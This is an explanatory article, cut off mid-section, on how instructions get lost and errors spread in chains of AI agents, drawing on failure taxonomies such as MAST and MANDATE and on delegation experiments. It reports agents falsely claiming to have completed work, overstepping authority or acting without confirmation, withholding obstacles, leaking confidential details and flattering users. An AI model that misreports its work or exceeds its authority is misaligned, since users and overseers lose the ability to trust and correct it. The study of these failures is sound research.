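# How instructions get lost and errors spread in chains of AI agents

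## How a task passes through a chain of agents

An AI agent is software in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps, taking an action, reading the outcome and choosing the next action until it stops. Organisations at first mostly deployed these agents on their own. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) described a shift towards groups of agents that pass work among themselves, and warned that agents that are each safe alone can still be unsafe as a group. By March 2026, coding agents widely supported passing work between agents, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

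One agent passes work to another by writing a description of it. The second agent does the work and writes back. In a longer chain, the last agent may never see the user's own words, only what the previous agent wrote about them. Its findings return to the user through the same agents.

### An agent and its context window

The language model inside an agent only produces text. Ordinary software around it, which developers call a harness, picks out the model's requests to use a tool (a web search, a database query, a command on a computer), runs the tool and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Subagents vs Agent Skills*, write the loop as follows. At turn $t$ the model $\pi$ reads its context $c_t$ and produces a response $r_t$, a choice of tool $k_t$ and the arguments $x_t$ for that tool. The harness runs the tool, obtains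 an output $o_t$ and appends everything to the context:

$$(r_t, k_t, x_t) = \pi(c_t), \qquad o_t = E(k_t, x_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = c_t \oplus (r_t, k_t, x_t, o_t)$$

Here $E$ is the software that executes tools and $\oplus$ means "append". The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer. A run's trace is the record of its messages and tool calls.

At turn $t$, the model has only $c_t$ and what it learned in training to work from. The context can't grow longer than the context window, which developers measure in tokens (chunks of text about the size of a short word). Long jobs reach this limit, and a common response is compaction, in which the harness replaces the long working history with a summary so that the work can continue. Problems tend to start well before the window is full, though. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, warns that test logs, search notes and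 command output can bury the requirements and decisions in a conversation, and that the session becomes less reliable as this material piles up, even with a large window.

### What a sub-agent starts with

An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task, assigns the parts and assembles the results. A sub-agent carries out a part that another agent assigned to it. It receives written instructions, called a brief, and sends back a written report of what it did and found. In a handoff, one agent passes work to another through a brief or a report.

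In the notation above, starting a sub-agent is a tool call in which $E$ launches a second loop with its own context. That context begins as the brief, $c_0 = x_t$, plus any standing instructions the harness adds for that kind of sub-agent. So if the user stated a requirement in the first message and the orchestrator left it out of $x_t$, the sub-agent cannot take it into account, however capable the model is. When the second loop ends, the orchestrator receives only the sub-agent's last response, not the steps that led to it.

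Working systems follow this scheme closely. In *Hermes* (2026), where agents solve a problem by delegating parts of the reasoning, a sub-agent never sees the original problem. The sub-agents in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), which turn physics theory into machine-checkable proofs, cannot see the orchestrator's conversation and act only on the instructions, notes and files they receive. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, a sub-agent by default sees neither the conversation so far nor the files the main agent has already read.

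Some sub-agents can draw on more than their brief, which affects what the brief must contain. Most sub-agents in Claude Code also load the project's standing instruction files, but the built-in ones for searching and planning don't, so Anthropic advises users to restate any rule that must reach them. In OpenAI's agent sessions, the orchestrator and its sub-agents share one set of files, so a brief can point to a document instead of retelling it. *Organizing Context in a Multi-Agent Harness* (Bengre and Curme, 2026) describes removing the isolation altogether with a "fork", a sub-agent that inherits the orchestrator's whole conversation. It recommends forks for continuing work already under way and isolated sub-agents for reviewing work, because a reviewer that inherits the orchestrator's reasoning may lean towards the same conclusions.

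Designers accept this narrow channel largely because it keeps the orchestrator's context short. A sub-agent can read dozens of files and return a paragraph. Piriyakulkij and colleagues measured the effect on 64 long tasks by comparing sub-agents with a single agent that loaded the same know-how into its own context. With stronger models, such as GPT-5.3 Codex and Kimi K2.6, sub-agents reduced the longest context that any one agent had to process on over 80% of tasks, though they used substantially more tokens in total. Sub-agents can also save time. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that running sub-agents and their searches in parallel cut the time the company's research tool took on complex queries by up to 90%. The Singapore government's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) points out that separate agents can also have separate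 permissions, so an agent that reviews documents need not be able to alter them. Developers disagree about how often these gains outweigh the drawbacks of the handoffs.

### Pipelines and orchestrators

Most chains follow one of two layouts, or mix them. In a fixed pipeline, a programmer decides the order of the agents in advance, and each agent's output becomes the next one's input. This suits work whose steps are known beforehand. With an orchestrator, a model decides during the run how to divide the task, how many sub-agents to start and what each should do. (IMDA also lists a "swarm", in which agents work at the same time and hand off to one another as needed.)

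Anthropic chose an orchestrator for its research tool because nobody can predict the steps of an open-ended search. The lead agent analyses the question, makes a plan and starts several sub-agents with different search tasks. It then reads their findings and decides whether to start more. Once it has enough, the system passes the findings to a separate agent that matches claims to sources. This last step works like a pipeline stage. A programmer can write and test the handoff text between two pipeline stages once, but an orchestrator writes a new brief every time, and often no person reads it before the sub-agent does.

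Sub-agents can have sub-agents of their own. Each handoff is a hop, and the chain depth is the number of agents the work passes through in series. Claude Code allows three layers of sub-agents below the main conversation by default, so the chain depth can reach four. The interface in OpenAI's *Multi-agent* sets no fixed limit on depth.

### One delegation from request to answer

An invented example shows the steps. A user asks an agent to correct 1,200 customer addresses in a company database, and sets four requirements:

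- Leave records under legal hold untouched. (A legal hold obliges a company to preserve records as they are, usually because of a lawsuit.)
- Stop and ask if more than 5% of the addresses, that is more than 60, fail to match the postal register.
- Do a trial run before changing anything.
- Return a log of every change.

The legal hold, the 5% limit and the trial run are binding requirements, which means they rule out certain actions until they are met. For instance, no live change is allowed until the trial run has taken place. A preference, such as a wish for postcodes in capital letters, does not rule out any action. The orchestrator passes the job to a planner, which works out the procedure and passes the editing to a worker. The chain depth is three, with two hops down and two hops back.

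The request enters the orchestrator's context word for word. The orchestrator then writes a brief, and the system's designers have usually specified very little about what it must contain. In *AOrchestra* (2026), a system that creates sub-agents as it needs them, the form for delegating a task requires only an instruction and a choice of model, while background information and a list of permitted tools are optional. The equivalent form in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) has a single field for "the task and all context the subagent needs to complete it". Software can check that such a field isn't empty, but it can't easily check that the text includes the legal hold. Anthropic found that a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Given an early brief that amounted to "research the semiconductor shortage",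 one sub-agent looked into the car-industry chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025.

The worker now runs its own loop, in which it queries the database, compares addresses and makes changes. One of the user's requirements is already hard to meet at this point, because the worker may have no way to ask the user a question directly. Claude Code, for example, does not give sub-agents the tool for asking the user questions, except for forks. A worker without that tool has to put its question to another agent, typically by ending its run with a report that contains the question, which reaches the user only if the agents above pass it on.

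When the worker stops, its last message becomes its report, and the planner has to decide whether to accept the work, send it back or look more closely. It first has to confirm that the task is finished. OpenAI's documentation warns that a completed "create" or "wait" action does not mean that the sub-agent has finished its task. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, an older edition of the Claude Code documentation, says that Claude sometimes reported results for a background sub-agent that was still running, a fault that Anthropic has since fixed. Once the task is finished, the planner could accept the report without checking it, or it could use a code check or a model checker. In a code check, ordinary software tests the result without any model judging it. For example, a short query can count the altered records that are under legal hold, and the count should be zero. A model checker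 is a language model that judges whether a result is correct or meets the requirements.

In the last step, the planner writes its own report, and the orchestrator turns it into an answer for the user. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, the main agent may summarise a sub-agent's report again here, so a developer who wants the user to see the sub-agent's exact wording has to ask for that in the instructions.

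### How delegating differs from using a tool

An agent starts a sub-agent in the same way as it runs a database query, which makes it easy to treat the two alike. A2A Project's *A2A and MCP*, which introduces an open standard for messages between agents, says that tools have structured inputs and outputs and usually act predictably, while agents reason, plan and behave less predictably. If an agent calls an address-lookup tool without a compulsory postcode, the tool returns an error, but if a planner leaves the 5% limit out of a brief, no error appears and the worker fills the gap with its own reading of the task. *SemaClaw* (2026), which presents a framework for personal AI agents, describes the interface to a sub-agent as "fundamentally a prompt", which the sub-agent interprets according to its own role and context.

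A lookup tool returns the record it found, whereas a sub-agent writes an account of its work for a reader that did not watch it. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that, in the A2A standard, the delegating agent sees a description of the other agent, the task's identifier and the states the task passes through. It does not see the other agent's tools, memory or plan.

Designers can make a sub-agent somewhat more like a tool by specifying the inputs it needs and the outputs it must return. Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested this with two sets of instruction packages. With packages written by people, which rarely specified inputs or outputs, a single agent that read the instructions itself matched or beat sub-agents on every model. With packages that did specify them, sub-agents did better. The second set also contained step-by-step procedures distilled from successful runs on the same tasks,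 so the specifications probably weren't the only reason for the sub-agents' better results.

Delegating a task also transfers authority. The worker can edit the customer database because someone gave it access. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that this transfer of authority and responsibility separates delegating a task from merely dividing it. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on human organisations, where it means the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. They consider this range wide for current AI systems, covering any request that does not trigger a safety rule. A slight misreading of the user's intent can then pass from agent A to B to C without being challenged. The argument is conceptual, but it fits the address example well, since editing an address looks harmless to an agent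 that has not been told about the legal hold.

### A loss at each hop

Each of the four hops in the example could go wrong in an unremarkable way:

- From orchestrator to planner, "leave records under legal hold untouched" becomes "take care with records under legal hold", which turns a binding requirement into advice.
- From planner to worker, the brief mentions the trial run and the log but omits the 5% limit, so the worker carries on after 84 addresses, or 7%, fail to match.
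- From worker to planner, the report states that the trial run and the live run are complete, and leaves out the 84 addresses, for which the worker picked the nearest match.
- From planner to orchestrator, the detailed log shrinks to one line: "1,200 addresses corrected, all changes logged."

That last line is a false success report, meaning a report that work was done or checked when it was not. The term applies even when the agent that wrote the report had no way of knowing it was false, as with the planner here. The order in which details disappear may not be random. *Sequential subagents*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, says that when agents summarise one another's summaries, source links, qualifiers and open questions disappear first. This is a teacher's rule of thumb without a measurement behind it, but the 84 unmatched addresses are an open question of this kind.

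Instruction fidelity is the degree to which the user's requirements still govern the last agent's actions. In this example it is low by the second hop, even though the worker broke no instruction in its own brief. Researchers who study the traces of failed runs sort such breakdowns into named types, called failure modes. The damage can also spread outside the chain. If a billing agent later sends invoices to the 84 guessed addresses, the worker's mistake has caused a new one in an agent that relied on its output. This is called error propagation.

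## What studies of failed runs have found

Most studies of failed runs start from MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published in 2025. It sorts breakdowns like those in the address example into 14 failure modes. Three more taxonomies appeared in October 2026, covering debates between agents, agents that cannot see one another's files, and complaints from users. Together they describe well which failures occur and roughly how often, but they explain little about the causes.

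### How the Berkeley researchers built MAST

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, began with 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines, from five software frameworks for building groups of agents. Agents in two of the frameworks, ChatDev and MetaGPT, acted as the staff of a software company, and those in a third, AG2, worked on mathematics problems. The annotators started without a list of expected failures. They used an approach from social science called grounded theory, in which they read the traces, noted what went wrong and grouped their notes until further traces showed no new kinds of failure.

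Three annotators then labelled small batches of traces separately, discussed their disagreements and reworded the definitions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the proportion of labels on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The annotators reached 0.88, which is high, but they had settled the definitions together, so someone who only read the finished list would probably agree with them less often. Kappa was 0.79 on two frameworks that had not been used to build the taxonomy.

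Reading traces by hand is slow, so OpenAI's o1 labelled the rest, using the definitions and some worked examples. In a test against human labels, it reached a kappa of 0.77. It found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and people had also marked about 83% of the failures it marked. The resulting dataset contains 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, with agents running on models from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families.

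### The 14 failure modes

MAST groups failures into three categories. System design issues (modes 1.1 to 1.5) make up 44.2% of failures in the dataset, misalignment between agents (2.1 to 2.6) makes up 32.3%, and problems with task verification (3.1 to 3.3) make up 23.5%. The last column of the table, which is not part of MAST, marks the modes that resemble a breakdown in the address example: a misread goal, lost context, a false report or missing verification.

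| Mode | What happens | Share of all failures | Kind of breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Disobey task specification | The result breaks a requirement or constraint of the task | 11.8% | Misread goal |
| 1.2 Disobey role specification | An agent steps outside its assigned role, for example by taking another agent's decisions | 1.5% | – |
| 1.3 Step repetition | An agent repeats steps that it has already completed | 15.7% | – |
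| 1.4 Loss of conversation history | Recent messages drop out of the context and the agent falls back to an earlier state | 2.8% | Lost context |
| 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | Agents do not recognise that they should stop | 12.4% | – |
| 2.1 Conversation reset | The exchange restarts for no good reason and loses its progress | 2.2% | Lost context |
| 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | An agent faces unclear or incomplete information and carries on without asking | 6.8% | Misread goal |
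| 2.3 Task derailment | The agents drift away from the objective | 7.4% | Misread goal |
| 2.4 Information withholding | An agent has information that another one needs and does not pass it on | 0.85% | Lost context |
| 2.5 Ignored other agent's input | An agent receives information or advice and disregards it | 1.9% | Lost context |
| 2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action differs from what its own reasoning called for | 13.2% | False report, in some cases |
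| 3.1 Premature termination | The run ends before the agents have met the objectives | 6.2% | Missing verification |
| 3.2 No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result, or the check covers only part of it | 8.2% | Missing verification |
| 3.3 Incorrect verification | An agent checks the result and reaches the wrong verdict | 9.1% | Missing verification |

By this grouping, misread goals account for 26% of the failures and missing verification for 23.5%. Another 28% come from agents repeating steps or not knowing when to stop, neither of which played a part in the address example. In one case of a misread goal, a user asked ChatDev for a chess program that took moves in standard chess notation, such as "Qd4", and the agents built one that took pairs of coordinates.

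Lost context comes to less than 8%, and information withholding, the mode closest to a planner leaving the 5% limit out of a brief, to less than 1%. These figures probably understate how much is lost in handoffs. To mark information withholding, an annotator has to notice that one agent had information another needed and didn't send it. That is possible in a short exchange, such as the MAST example in which an agent in charge of a phone app had the information that the login name was a phone number but didn't pass it to the supervising agent, which kept trying to log in with the wrong details. In a longer trace, the annotator is more likely to see only the result, such as a worker that carried on past the 5% limit, and to record that the agents disobeyed the task (mode 1.1). The count for that mode probably includes many such losses.

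MAST also has no separate failure mode for false reports of success. An agent that writes "all changes logged" without having logged them might fall under reasoning-action mismatch, and a checker that approves broken work falls under incorrect verification. The dataset therefore has no figure for how often agents falsely report success.

### Reading the percentages

The shares in the table add up to 100% because they are fractions of all the failures that the model labelled, and one run can contain several. The share of runs with a given failure is higher. If a mode counts at most once per run, then

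$$r_m = s_m \times \bar{L}$$

where $s_m$ is the mode's share of all failures, $\bar{L}$ is the average number of failure modes per run, and $r_m$ is the share of runs in which the mode occurs. Suppose that runs contained three modes on average (an invented figure). Disobeying the task specification would then occur in about 35% of runs, although it makes up only 11.8% of failures. A statement that "12% of runs fail because agents disobey the task" would be wrong about the share of runs, and it would also treat the label as the cause of the failure.

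The published shares also depend on the version of the paper. The latest, from October 2025, gives the figures used here, which come from 1,642 traces. It also includes the main result of an earlier version, a split of 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3% from 210 traces. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes that older split as MAST's finding. The categories rank in the same order in both splits, but the shares of individual failure modes changed more. Failing to ask for clarification, for example, fell from about 12% of failures to about 7%. The mix of frameworks explains some of these shifts, because frameworks fail in different ways. In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone apps, runs often ended too early, while agents in OpenManus tended to repeat steps.

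### What happened when the researchers tried fixes

Cemri and colleagues tested whether knowing the failure modes helps to remove them. In ChatDev, they rewrote the role descriptions so that agents kept to their roles and the senior agent had the last word. Success on 32 programming tasks rose from 8 (25.0%) to 11 (34.4%). In a separate change, they turned the fixed sequence of stages into a loop, which raised success to 13 tasks (40.6%). The loop ended when the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the others had dealt with all review comments, or when it reached a limit on rounds. With so few tasks, chance could account for much of the difference. On HumanEval, an easier programming test, the first change raised the score from 89.6% to 90.3%, and the second raised it to 91.5%.

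In AG2, a prompt with a clearer structure and a section on verification raised GPT-4's accuracy on mathematics problems from about 85% to 90%. Splitting the work between a solver, a coder and a verifier barely helped GPT-4 (85.5%) but raised GPT-4o's accuracy from about 84% to 89%. These are useful gains for little effort, but ChatDev still failed on most of the 32 tasks after similar changes, and Cemri and colleagues concluded that better prompts and agent layouts would not be enough.

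### Three taxonomies from October 2026

MAST covers agents that work for one user and mostly in one shared system. The October 2026 taxonomies are based on different material. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) covers debates, in which agents answer the same question and then react to one another's answers. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers agents with private files and permissions, each acting for a different person or organisation. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) sorts users' own accounts from Reddit into a taxonomy called MANDATE.

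| Study | Material | Categories | What the percentages count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues (MAST) | 1,642 traces from seven frameworks | 3 categories, 14 modes | Share of all labelled failures |
| Pitre and colleagues | 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer | 6 categories, 24 subtypes, some divided further | Share of failed debates |
| Shekkizhar and colleagues | More than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios | 4 categories, 20 modes | No rates for the modes |
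| Mittal and colleagues (MANDATE) | 6,623 failures described in 4,367 posts | 7 groups, 23 categories | Share of all described failures |

### Mistakes that other agents leave standing

Almost a quarter of the failures in MAST are failures of verification, and two of the newer studies examine what agents do with one another's mistakes. In the debates, usually three, five or seven agents answered a question separately, saw the others' answers and explanations, and could revise their own for up to five rounds. The questions came from eight test sets in fields such as medicine, finance and programming. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, summarised each failed debate and proposed labels with supporting evidence. Software merged duplicate labels, further model passes grouped them, and the researchers pruned the resulting taxonomy by hand. People described 200 failed debates without seeing the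 taxonomy, and the errors they named fitted one of its specific labels 93.4% of the time.

The six categories are reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination and the use of tools or evidence. Pitre and colleagues found failures of recovery or correction in 94.9% of the failed debates and failures of consensus in 83.4%. In 62.1% of them, the group kept a wrong reading of the question after a correction, and in 59.6% the agents agreed too early. These are shares of runs, so they can't be compared directly with MAST's percentages.

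The 94.9% is less striking than it looks, because a debate that ends in a wrong answer has failed to recover almost by definition, and at least one of the recovery labels refers to the correct final answer. A comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. A model that did not know how these debates had ended found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of the successful debates and the same share of the failed ones. A misreading persisted after correction in 8% of the successful debates and 60% of the failed ones. Successful groups therefore seem to have made mistakes about as often as failed groups but corrected them more often. Part of the gap may come from the method, because the prompt for the failed debates presupposed that something had gone wrong. The researchers therefore interpret only the large differences.

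Debates show how agents respond to each other's claims, though they differ from chains of delegated work because nobody writes a brief and all the agents see the same question. When most agents began with a wrong answer, the group reached the right one only about a third of the time. Correct agents in the minority failed more than twice as often as they succeeded in changing the outcome.

Shekkizhar and colleagues observed something similar in a setting closer to real work, running the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor on much newer models such as Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. No agent in their traces fetched a source again or repeated a query to test another agent's factual claim, though agents did sometimes redo a calculation. Agents also noticed contradictions but failed to act on them. A shopping agent that needed eight tents saw that a warehouse's public schedule contradicted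 the seller's claim of short supply. It asked about the contradiction, then gave up on the purchase although 40 tents were in stock. Analysis agents did much of the tagging for this study and may have missed some checks, so the true number could be slightly above zero. The result is still much stronger than one would expect from MAST's 23.5%.

### Information that stays with one agent

The study of agents with private files also found a kind of loss that MAST hardly covers. Each agent ran in its own sealed environment with its own documents, tools and instructions, and could reach the others only by message. About three quarters of the scenarios were cooperative, such as legal work in which a lead agent had to assemble a document from material that two to four specialists held. The researchers built their taxonomy by tagging events automatically, refining the tags by reading traces, and checking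 the important ones against logs of what had actually happened in each environment.

The taxonomy's four categories follow the course of an exchange: discovery and delegation (5 modes), grounding and consistency (5), verification (4), and conduct and fidelity (6). Grounding here means that the agents share a correct understanding of who holds what.

Lead agents could list the other agents at any time, but whether they contacted them depended mostly on whether the task said which documents those agents held. When it didn't, leads often did the work alone. In one case, Codex wrote a legal memo on market shares without contacting any of three specialists, and listed an expert's report and a sales spreadsheet as "not provided". Two of the specialists held these files, but a reader of the memo could not have known that. The memo still scored 0.75 out of 1 because the score was based only on the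 finished document.

Findings also got lost after an agent had asked for them. A coordinator handling a discount request asked a legal specialist for the official review and received a record approving the discount with conditions, including a 7% cap on price rises at renewal. The coordinator never passed the record to the agent responsible for the customer database, so the decision in the database lacked the conditions. Under MAST, this would presumably count as withheld information. Shekkizhar and colleagues call it "delegation without integration". They use a separate mode, "scope distortion", for sub-tasks that drop, narrow or broaden a constraint such as a price ceiling or a required approval. That mode would cover the planner that left the 5% limit out of its brief.

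Other failures arise because the agents serve different parties. Some buyers' agents revealed their budgets to sellers. In a dispute over a service contract, both sides filed the same $24,000 settlement and passed all ten outcome checks, but the vendor's agent scored 4 out of 10 for conduct because it had disclosed confidential details about the cause of the outage. These problems matter less within one company's chain of agents, though sub-agents with separate permissions can have them too.

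The study does not report how often each of its 20 failure modes occurs. The researchers ran each model in the coding software that suited it best, so they could not fully separate the effects of the model from those of the software. They therefore limit their claims to which failures occur.

### What users report

MANDATE starts from what the user expected. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts, written between January 2025 and June 2026, from eight Reddit communities, some focused on coding and others on AI agents more broadly. They built the categories by reading 120 posts that described failures, then used GPT-5.1 to search larger samples for missed categories, which added six. GPT-5.1 then classified the whole collection. They counted only complaints about how an agent had handled a task, and excluded cases where it wasn't capable enough. Most of these users were working directly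 with one agent, so their reports mainly concern the first handoff, from the user to an agent.

The seven groups, with their shares of all described failures, are:

- termination and use of resources, 29.0%
- adherence to instructions and plans, 26.8%
- misrepresentation, 17.3%
- overstepping or misjudging authority, 15.7%
- social behaviour, such as flattery or overconfidence, 6.8%
- exposure of information, 2.5%
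- meeting a target without achieving its purpose, 1.9%

The largest category, at 15.4%, is an agent that keeps running without making progress. Ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) and departing from the agreed plan (11.5%) are next. These results resemble those in MAST, where repeated steps make up 15.7% of failures, missed stopping points 12.4% and disobeyed task specifications 11.8%. The same problems rank near the top in two very different sources, although the closeness of the numbers is probably a coincidence.

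MANDATE's main addition is false reports. In 10.3% of the described failures, the agent said it had done something it had not. One user learned that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting otherwise. MANDATE also covers agents that do more than the user asked (7.5%) or take a serious step without asking for confirmation (4.2%). Complaints about how an agent delegates to sub-agents make up only 0.6%, which may reflect what users can see more than how often delegation goes wrong.

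In the same data, the rate of ignored instructions depends heavily on the denominator. They account for 13.0% of the described failures, but appear in up to 20% of the posts that describe any failure and in about 0.5% of all the posts collected.

Mittal and colleagues then showed 73 experienced users short scenarios, covering five of the categories per person, and asked which failures they had experienced. Across categories, the number of Reddit reports of a failure did not correlate with how many participants had experienced it (Spearman's ρ = 0.03). Excessive flattery or apology accounts for 1.3% of the Reddit failures, but 13 of the 16 people who rated it had experienced it. Each category had only 14 to 17 raters, so the survey figures are rough, but they are enough to show that the Reddit shares don't measure how common each failure is. Participants also expected more serious failures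 to be harder to notice (ρ = −0.61), and they considered false reports of actions both serious and hard to notice. Users can't post about a failure they never discover, so the Reddit counts probably understate false reports.

### What the counts can show

Much of the evidence behind MAST comes from models several generations older than those of late 2026. Some of its frameworks also give agents fixed job titles and a fixed order of work, unlike an orchestrator that plans as it goes. Some failures from that period were formatting errors. In the error logs of *MASLab* (2025), a collection of multi-agent methods in one codebase, badly formatted responses caused more than half of one framework's failures on two of three tests when it ran on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Stronger models probably make far fewer of these errors. The share of Reddit complaints about adherence to instructions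 and plans fell from 31% to 21% between January 2025 and June 2026, which may reflect better instruction-following or a rise in other complaints. Shekkizhar and colleagues' traces show that newer models still skip checks and lose constraints, but it is unknown how much less often they do so than the models in MAST.

Models assigned most of the labels, and their errors don't necessarily cancel out. In a test on 95 Reddit posts, GPT-5.1 found only about 66% of the failures that people identified. If a classifier misses some kinds of failure more than others, it distorts each kind's share as well as the total. The distortion is greatest for rare modes. Information withholding, for example, makes up 0.85% of the failures in MAST, and a small number of wrong labels could double or halve that figure.

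The categories are partly a matter of choice. An early workshop version of the Berkeley study, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, had 18 modes in four categories, while the final taxonomy, MAST, has 14 in three. Some cases also fit MAST badly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared three case studies of forecasting agents with MAST. In one, later agents in a pipeline committed to a confident forecast without checking that the earlier evidence had any substance, which is plainly a verification failure. In another, agents settled on a midpoint between their estimates, which matched no single mode. The paper placed this case closest to mode 2.4, which it described as agents drifting towards different interpretations, but mode 2.4 in MAST is information withholding.

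A single cause can also produce several labels. When the planner omitted the 5% limit, an annotator could record that the worker disobeyed the task, that it failed to ask for clarification and that nobody verified the result properly. Restoring one sentence to the brief might have prevented all three. A type of error can also be common but do little harm. In the successful debates, nearly all the groups made some error and still reached the right answer. Counting errors only in failed runs cannot show which ones are harmful. Other research tries to find the agent and the step at fault in each failed run.

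Pitre and colleagues got better evidence of causes by changing one feature of their debates at a time and comparing results on the same questions. Letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the group from three agents to seven made reasoning errors rarer, but groups overruled correct minorities more often, and the overall failure rate did not change significantly. Giving the agents explicit roles made no detectable difference. Adding a supervisor made groups switch back and forth between answers less often but did not reduce failures.

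## How instructions change on the way to the sub-agent

Disobeying the task specification is one of the more common failures in MAST, but the label does not show whether a sub-agent ignored its brief or received a wrong one. In several experiments from 2026, researchers could distinguish the two cases because they had both the original request and the brief that an agent wrote from it. They found that orchestrators sometimes misread the goal, so the sub-agent correctly carries out the wrong task. They also found that a brief can mention a binding requirement and still leave the sub-agent free to ignore it.

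### Vague briefs and wrong briefs

The briefs in Anthropic's research tool were at first too short. Besides the duplicated work on the semiconductor shortage, Anthropic reported in 2025 that sub-agents left gaps or failed to find what they needed. Early versions also misjudged how many sub-agents a question needed and started 50 for simple ones. Anthropic responded with rules of thumb, such as one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, or two to four sub-agents with 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison. This account comes from engineers and doesn't measure how often sub-agents misread their briefs. But the finished system, with Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents, outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2% on the company's internal research test.

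Delegation did much worse in a more recent comparison. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) gave four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B) questions made up of independent parts, such as the publication years of five books or the economic growth of four countries. These questions should suit delegation, because an orchestrator can send each part to its own sub-agent and collect the answers. Some questions were about older facts, which a model might remember from training, and others were about facts from 2025 and 2026, which it had to look up.

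The orchestrators had no search tool of their own, and each sub-agent ran on the same model as its orchestrator. The table shows the average share of parts that each set-up answered correctly.

| Set-up | Older facts | Recent facts |
|---|---|---|
| One agent without search | 53% | 1% |
| One agent with search | 77% | 75% |
| Orchestrator that may delegate | 74% | 64% |
| Orchestrator that must delegate | 77% | 66% |

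A single agent with search did almost as well on recent facts as on older ones, while both forms of delegation did about ten percentage points worse on the recent ones. Compulsory delegation did worse than the single agent in 21 of the 32 combinations of model, question set and period, and better in 10. GPT-5 lost the most, getting 89% of the growth rates for 2025 right when it searched for itself and 35% when it had to delegate. Qwen, the weakest of the four models on most question sets, did better with compulsory delegation in six of its eight combinations.

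These results don't contradict Anthropic's. Anthropic tested broad research tasks that can exceed one agent's context, whereas a single agent can easily look up five books in a row, so delegation had little benefit here. Some of the question sets are also small, with 20 questions about recent books and 12 about recent Nobel prizes.

### Details that the user never gave

The questions listed book titles without identifying them as books, and orchestrators often added a type of work, such as "novel" or "film". GPT-5 did so in up to 98% of its briefs about older titles. With compulsory delegation, 93% of these additions were correct, compared with 6% for books published in 2026. Orchestrators seldom named an author for the newer books, and every author they named was wrong.

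One question included *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 asked its sub-agent for the release year of Lord Huron's song of the same name. The sub-agent correctly answered 2015 and had no information showing that the user meant the novel. In another case, GPT-5 asked for the year of "the most notable film or short film" called *The Calamity Club*, which is also a 2026 novel. The novel appeared three times in the sub-agent's search results, but the sub-agent guessed 1913, and GPT-5 gave that as its final answer.

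Single agents made such mistakes too: when GPT-5 did its own searches, only 63% of the types it added for recent books were correct. But a single agent that searches for a film and finds a novel still has the user's full list in its context and can correct the type. The sub-agent had one title and an instruction to look for a film. It had no information about what the year was for or what else was on the list, either of which might have suggested a book.

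The orchestrators' instructions may have made this worse. Stojanovska and colleagues told them to make each sub-task self-contained, which is sensible when an orchestrator knows the missing details but encourages it to guess when it doesn't. Forbidding such additions would also rule out helpful ones. In one case, the orchestrator correctly named Kristen Ashley as the author of *Sebring*, which helped the sub-agent find the right book. Sending the user's original words along with the brief might keep the useful additions while giving the sub-agent a chance to notice the wrong ones.

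### Obstacles that sub-agents did not report

An orchestrator can write a better second brief if it learns why the first attempt failed, but the orchestrators often didn't find out. On parts of questions where a web page refused access, single agents still found the right answer about 73% of the time, compared with 54% under compulsory delegation and 52% under optional delegation. A single agent sees the error message and can try another source, while an orchestrator sees only what the sub-agent reports. In one run, an orchestrator told its sub-agent to use the World Bank's website, which blocked automated access. The sub-agent didn't mention this, and the orchestrator sent more requests that were also blocked.

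Missing reports probably don't explain the whole gap. Each sub-agent could run only two searches and open three pages, while a single agent had one allowance for the whole question and could use more of it on a difficult part. Stojanovska and colleagues also told sub-agents to report the pages they couldn't open. When GPT-5 had to delegate, this instruction raised its accuracy on recent growth rates from 35% to 44%, which was still about half of what it achieved alone. The same instruction lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 73% to 64%.

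### Misjudging what another agent knows

To write a good brief, an agent has to judge what the reader already knows. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) explored whether recorded failures of this judgement can serve as test questions for models. They started with traces that MAST labels as misalignment between agents. A trace qualified only if one agent had an identifiable role, belief or piece of knowledge, a second agent acted without taking it into account, and the record supported a clear question about what the first agent knew and what the second should therefore have done.

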